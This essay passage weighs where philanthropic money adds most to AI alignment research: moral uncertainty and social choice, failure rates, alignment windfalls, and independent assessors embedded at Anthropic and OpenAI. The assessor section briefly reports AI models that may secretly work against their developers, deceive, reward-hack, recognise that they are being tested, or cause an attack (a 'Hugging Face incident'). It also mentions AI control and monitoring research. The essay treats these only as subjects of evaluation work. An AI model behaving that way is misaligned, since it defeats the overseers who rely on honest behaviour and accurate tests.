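Even when companies do too little research, a foundation or government may not fund it well. Arrow asked how public funders should decide how much to spend on research, and how they could make sure that researchers use the money efficiently. He thought funders could at best estimate future returns from past ones, and that even past returns would be very hard to calculate. They would be harder still to calculate for moral philosophy, where people disagree about which past work succeeded.

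The $1 benefit per person in the example is also impossible to observe. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that people have a reason to understate what a public good is worth to them if they expect to pay accordingly. They may exaggerate if they expect someone else to pay. People surveyed about the value of an unwritten study on moral uncertainty could do little more than guess.

Even if survey answers are accurate, their sum leaves out chickens, which have no money, and people born in 2150, who can't answer yet, unless somebody decides to include them. People also can't opt out of a public good, so it can leave some of them worse off. For example, some farmers would lose income if AI companies adopted a rule that protects hens. If 60 million people each gained $1 from a rule and 40 million each lost $1, the net gain of $20 million would exceed the study's cost, but whether it justifies the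 losses is one of the value questions the study was meant to help answer.

*A Science Funding Contrarian* (Issues in Science and Technology) reviews the work of Terence Kealey, who argues that government support for science is wasteful and that industry and private philanthropy would provide the research society needs. The review calls this view wrongheaded and dangerous. The dispute matters less to a foundation, since Kealey would count it among the alternatives to government. *Funding a Revolution* (National Academies, 1999) stresses that open basic research guides and complements companies' own applied work. If this is also true of research on questions of value, a published method for handling moral uncertainty could lead companies to do more work on the problem.

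Arrow advised trying many approaches in the early stages of research and dropping the less promising ones as evidence comes in. The foundation could apply this by funding perhaps 20 groups with different moral and political views at $500,000 each, which would reduce the risk that one funder's opinions decide the result. Critch observes that discussions of AI ethics often turn into attempts by people and institutions to impose their values on others, and a donor with $10 million is well placed to do so.

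### Questions that may have no usable answer

No amount of research will find a rule that pleases a majority in every comparison among the three groups of parents, because the majority preferences run in a circle. The problem is more general than this example. Arrow is best known for a theorem he published in 1951 about ways of turning individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. He proved that no method can always give a consistent result while also meeting three conditions:

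- if everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group;
- the group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two;
- no single person's ranking always decides the outcome.

The theorem means that researchers have to give something up, but they can still study which sacrifice does the least harm. For example, they could ask parents how strongly they feel as well as how they rank the options. If group B would be horrified by an answer while groups A and C would barely mind a referral, sending pupils to a teacher is a reasonable compromise. But this requires a way to compare the strength of different people's feelings, and some parents may exaggerate theirs.

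Comparison is also the main difficulty with moral uncertainty. The chicken calculation valued a bird's suffering at $5 so that the system could weigh it against the money saved. If one moral theory forbids causing pain for profit and another weighs harms against benefits, there may be no common unit. A procedure that people consider fair might then be more useful than a formula. Jan Leike has proposed recording groups discussing value questions, training a model on those discussions, and using it to simulate discussions of new questions. A company could use this to learn what a thoughtful group would probably conclude, although that conclusion could be wrong.

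A small chance of success may be enough to justify the research. In the example, a study costs $5 million and would be worth $100 million if useful, so it is worth funding if its chance of being useful is above 5 percent. That chance may be too optimistic for a question on which philosophers have disagreed for centuries, but it is more plausible for a narrower one, such as when an assistant should mention a tenant's rights.

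Another response is to build obedient AI first and have it help with value questions later, since it might be much better at philosophy than people are. Supporters of this plan regard value alignment as the harder problem, and so the one where it makes more sense to wait for help. Critch calls it "a terrible idea" to leave questions of social choice to future AI systems, because people who have not worked on those questions will be less able to check whether the answers are reasonable.

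The two positions are partly compatible. People will probably use AI for this research whatever anyone recommends, and they will need some understanding of the subject to notice the AI's mistakes. One reply to Critch added that methods for fairness and social choice will need a way to learn what people prefer, since no simple formula captures it. Progress on instruction-following may therefore help with value questions, and companies may well make that progress for commercial reasons, but they have less reason to train people who can judge AI's work on those questions.

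### Who should decide

Neglecting these questions may be better than having a company answer them for everyone. So many people use ChatGPT that a single decision about what it tells farmers could affect more animals than most national laws do. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI says that it writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. The tenant and the chickens have no role in this arrangement, so their interests count only as far as OpenAI decides to consider them.

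A company's answer can also outlast the opinions it was based on. In 1952, as Lumen Learning's chapter recounts, the British government prosecuted Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, for homosexual acts. An AI system that followed the official morality of the time would have helped with the prosecution, and if millions of people had relied on it for advice, they might have taken longer to change their minds. Letting users disagree with one another, even when many are wrong, at least lets the debate continue.

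However, a company can't avoid these questions by declining to study them. An assistant that simply writes the landlord's letter in effect has a policy on how to weigh tenants' interests, and an agent that applies a standard 3 percent discount rate has one for future people. Such defaults come from training data and from raters who weren't considering these questions. They may vary less across the world than people's opinions do, because so many people use the same few models.

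Publishing the rules makes it easier for outsiders to object. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says it wants AI that more people can "understand, and help shape". Outsiders can already understand it to some extent. Mowshowitz compared the new version of the Spec with the old one and noticed that OpenAI had removed the instruction to love humanity. OpenAI had described such deletions as retiring style guidance. Mowshowitz had no power to change the decision, though he could criticize it.

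## What outside funding can still add

Suppose a university group asks the foundation for $500,000 to improve a training method, and there is a 90 percent chance that a company would get the same result within a year anyway. Another group asks for $2 million for work that a company has only a 20 percent chance of doing in that time. The larger request would cost less per result that companies would not have produced within a year. If the foundation funded many requests like the first, only one in ten would produce such a result, so each such result would cost $5 million. For requests like the second, the cost would be $2.5 million.

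If a project costs *C* and the chance that a company would do it anyway is *P*, the foundation pays on average *C* / (1 − *P*) for each result that companies would not have produced. Applicants rarely know *P*, and they have a reason to guess low. The foundation can make its own estimate by asking four questions.

1. Would a company do this within a year? The signs include what companies advertise, publish and hire people to do.
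2. Can buyers see the fault that the work would fix?
3. Could a company that paid for the work keep enough of the benefit to cover the cost?
4. Does the work need independence from the company, for example because the company would prefer one answer to another?

Answering yes to any of the first three questions counts against a grant, and answering yes to the last counts in favor. The test measures only what a grant would add. The foundation still has to judge whether the result would be worth having, since companies, buyers and everyone else may be ignoring a project because it is useless. A year is also too short a horizon for problems that must be solved in many sequential steps, because starting early can matter even if companies would begin in year three.

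### Five proposals

| Proposal | Would a company do it within a year? | Can buyers see the fault? | Could a company keep the benefit? | Does it need independence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better tuning for office assistants | almost certainly | yes | for some months | no |
| Ways to judge answers that people cannot check | partly | rarely | partly | yes, to test the methods |
| Cutting failures from one in 1,000 to one in a million | the early part | only at first | less as failures get rarer | yes, to measure them |
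| Safety among interacting agents | where its own customers suffer | depends on who suffers | little | often |
| Methods for combining conflicting values | where a product needs a rule | no | very little | yes |

Proposals to tune office assistants better are the easiest for a donor to refuse. Customers notice when a report lacks a section they asked for, and OpenAI and Anthropic already compete on office work. AI21 Labs even gives its training examples away. Companies do neglect some skills of this kind, but if that is because customers hardly care about them, a donor who funds improvements does little good.

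A company will pay for better ways to check computer code, because bad code eventually fails and the customer complains. It has less reason to pay for ways to check a 30-year plan for a city's water supply, because the mistakes may appear long after the sale. When the foundation funds research on judging answers that people can't check, it could ask applicants who would find out if a wrong answer got past their method, and when. It should prefer projects where nobody would find out for years. To test a method, experts could hide errors in long-term plans and see whether non-experts find more of them with the method than without it. Outsiders should run this experiment, because a company that sells planning advice would want to find that its customers can check it.

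Some of the work of cutting failures from one in 1,000 to one in a million is also worth much more to a company than the rest. For example, a business might give an agent 10,000 tasks a year and lose $5,000 each time the agent fails.

| Failure rate | How often the business sees a failure | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | ten times a year | $50,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | once a year | $5,000 |
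| 1 in 100,000 | once in ten years | $500 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | once in a century | $50 |

The first tenfold improvement saves the business $45,000 a year, and the business will see the difference within months. The last saves it $450 a year. If the supplier has 100,000 such customers, the total is still $45 million a year, but the supplier would have trouble charging for the improvement because no customer can tell from experience whether an agent fails once in ten years or once in a century. The foundation should leave the early improvements to companies and pay for the last one, along with the $300,000 test that would measure it.

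Making an agent fail less often and getting an office assistant to follow longer specifications are both instruction-following research, and the same people might do both with similar methods. The foundation should still fund the work on very rare failures and decline to fund the work on the office assistant.

Companies will protect their customers' agents from strangers' agents, because customers lose money or secrets when that protection fails. They have little reason to stop obedient assistants from tying up a clinic's appointments. Studying that problem requires agents from several companies in one experiment, and a company may not want to show a competitor how its unreleased agents behave. A neutral laboratory would be more likely to get agents from all of them. The foundation would have to reconsider the funding each year, since Delaney and colleagues expected research on interacting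 agents to become more valuable to companies as agents spread.

Companies will probably do some work on value questions without outside funding. A company that sells an assistant to schools will write a rule about contraception before term starts, so a grant to draft one would probably replace the company's own work. The company has far less reason to study how an agent should take account of people who will live near a waste site in 200 years, or whether parents who lose under some voting method still accept the result. It also has a commercial stake in the answers, because some of them would make its product more expensive or less popular. For these questions, the main risk for the foundation is that the research produces nothing usable, and the foundation should weigh that risk against the cost.

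### Making safety profitable

A donor can also change what companies want to do, for example by looking for "alignment windfalls", the opposite of alignment taxes. A windfall is an investment that a company expects both to help align very powerful AI and to raise its profits within 3 to 12 months. RLHF is the standard example. It was expensive at first, but the better product soon repaid the cost. Jan Leike estimated that RLHF made up 5 to 20 percent of the total cost of the instruction-following version of GPT-3, counting researchers, contractors and computing.

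A startup changes its plans every month or two and tends to make small improvements to what already works, so it may never find a windfall, a safer method that would also earn more. A company that does find one has a reason to keep it secret. University researchers can try unproven ideas and publish them, but they often lack the computing power. A donor could therefore pay people to look for windfalls, test them at a realistic scale and tell companies about them.

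Elicit, which sells an AI research assistant, is the main example of a company built on a windfall. Its software divides a research task into steps modeled on systematic reviews, which are careful surveys of all the studies on a question. Each step is small enough for a person to supervise and for a fairly small model to carry out. Elicit's customers stake their reputations on what they write, so they want to see where each claim came from. The work that makes the system truthful therefore also makes it sell.

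This argument comes from someone who works at Elicit, whose customers are unusual. Unlike the woman who asked about her sister, they know how to check a source, and they suffer if it is wrong. The rest of the industry has instead moved towards single large models that find their own way of reasoning. If such a model turns out to be cheaper or more accurate than a series of supervised steps, customers will prefer it, and supervising the steps will again be a commercial disadvantage.

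A windfall also fails the first question of the test as soon as companies hear about it. The grant is meant to bring this about, so the foundation should pay for the discovery and a convincing trial, then stop. A method that makes a product more profitable may also bring its release forward, as RLHF did, so the foundation would need some reason to think the method makes later systems safer too.

### Showing people faults they cannot see

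Buyers can't demand a fix for a fault they don't know about. Volvo built its brand on safety and spent decades advertising how crumple zones and airbags would protect a family in a crash. But AI suppliers are unlikely to advertise a fault that all their models share, so somebody else has to point it out.

Assistants' flattery of users who ask about personal quarrels would be a good subject. Researchers could recruit both people in a quarrel, have one ask several assistants for advice, and use the other's account to see what the advice left out. They could publish a score for each assistant. If this cost $1 million and led three companies to spend $1 million each on reducing such flattery, the displacement rate would be −3, far better than the rate for any grant that competes with the companies' own research.

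*AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) gives examples from its publisher, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which funded Percy Liang at Stanford to create Cybench, a test of hacking ability that testers now commonly run on models before release. Coefficient Giving also supported LAB-Bench, which testers use to look for biological risks, and Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI trends because companies have little commercial reason to do so. These examples show that outside tests get used, but not how much more companies spent on the problems the tests revealed.

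A poor test can do harm by reassuring people, as the BBQ benchmark may when it is the only measure of bias a company reports. Even a good test will not create demand for a fix if buyers do not mind the fault. Landlords who learn that an assistant never mentions tenants' rights may see this as an advantage, so researchers would do better to publish the result for tenants' groups and legislators.

### Independent assessment

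Some faults are visible only from inside the company. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outsiders who saw only the finished model could not have caught what led to the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Testers of a finished model also learn little about the company's monitoring, and the model may recognize that it is being tested.

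On October 15, 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, partly because some of it was commercially sensitive, so it would let outsiders see the evidence and report their conclusions. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026) that six METR staff received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic doesn't pay METR and can't veto its reports, but can require it to remove certain kinds of information. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to welcome the assessors, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public at an expected valuation of more than $2 trillion and investors wanted to know that safety problems would not get in the way.

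METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but concluded that the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. A company reviewing itself would have had less reason to publish the second conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but readers have to trust its judgment because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers move faster.

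Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing between capabilities and safety, and that Anthropic dropped the check partway through. A foundation would need this kind of figure to know where a company puts the money that the foundation's grants free up.

In November OpenAI followed with four assessors, named in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

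| Assessor | What it will examine |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it |
| METR | misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking |
| Goodfire | what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers |

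According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, and OpenAI has agreed that Apollo may publicly explain the limits it worked under. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes another condition, that Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, though he is glad that OpenAI is getting the help.

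Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce's staff will have six weeks for the assessment, starting in early December, and OpenAI must approve each staff member. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers computing, equipment and office space. OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. That restriction is serious because OpenAI never intended to release the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. The OpenAI Foundation's safety committee will receive the full report, and Transluce will tell the public which requests for access OpenAI refused.

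Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its access is not comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

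Other critics doubt that the arrangement can work at all. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) wrote in September, a month before Anthropic's announcement, that METR had too few staff and close social ties to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it had. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally count as conflicted, and the comparison is fair. Anthropic's comparison with examiners stationed inside banks is too generous, because a bank can't dismiss its regulator. But an assessor with no power over a company can still give legislators, insurers and customers information they would not otherwise have.

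Independent assessment is a good use of outside money because company money would compromise its independence. METR accepts no funding from AI companies and no donations from frontier AI companies' employees. It depends on donations and a small contract with the European Union, although it uses significant free access to companies' models. METR estimated in its *november 2025 progress report* (2025) that each of its main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026, so the foundation's $10 million would have paid for two of them for a year. The foundation could require the assessors it funds to publish what they asked to see and what the company refused. It could also promise to keep paying them if a company ended their access, so they would not have to soften a report to protect their jobs.

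### What funders say about companies

Funders have used some of the same reasoning about incentives. *The case for independent AI safety funding*, written soon after a group of AI companies announced a $10 million safety fund, warns that companies tend to prefer solutions that improve their finances. It also argues that outside researchers can criticize companies more easily, and that companies hire established researchers but do little to train newcomers. It says companies largely neglect alignment theory, interpretability research on small models and robustness against hostile inputs. Robustness no longer belongs on that list, since companies now have to defend their chatbots and agents against attack.

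In *AI Companies' Safety Research Leaves Important Gaps*, Delaney and Guest call on governments and philanthropists to fill those gaps. But the gaps change, as happened with research on model organisms. A funder who used the 2024 list for a five-year program would have paid for some research that companies were about to take up.

Coefficient Giving's case for more funders depends less on companies than on other donors. It says it can usually offer outside donors grants that are 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as the marginal grants of Good Ventures, its largest funding partner. Good Ventures declines some promising projects, and a policy group may be more persuasive if its donors share its politics or come from its country. Many groups also want most of their income to come from sources other than Good Ventures, so a dollar from a new donor can allow Good Ventures to give roughly another dollar.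 Coefficient Giving is recruiting donors, so it has a reason to make the opportunities sound good. But it also admits that it was slow to see that more capable AI had made technical safety research more productive, and that it spent 2025 catching up.

It also points out that philanthropists gave about 20 times as much to reducing climate risk in 2023 as to AI safety and security in 2024. This comparison leaves out what companies spend, so it can't show which AI research lacks money. New donors may choose differently, as Humanity AI did with its call for proposals in September 2026.

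The need for outside funding can change quickly, as one of Coefficient Giving's own successes shows. It supported Redwood Research's early work on AI control at a time when Delaney and colleagues could find no company papers on the subject. The UK AI Security Institute has since taken up this work, and OpenAI now pays for extensive monitoring of its own models. A group seeking money to develop similar monitoring today would have to explain what OpenAI was likely to leave out.
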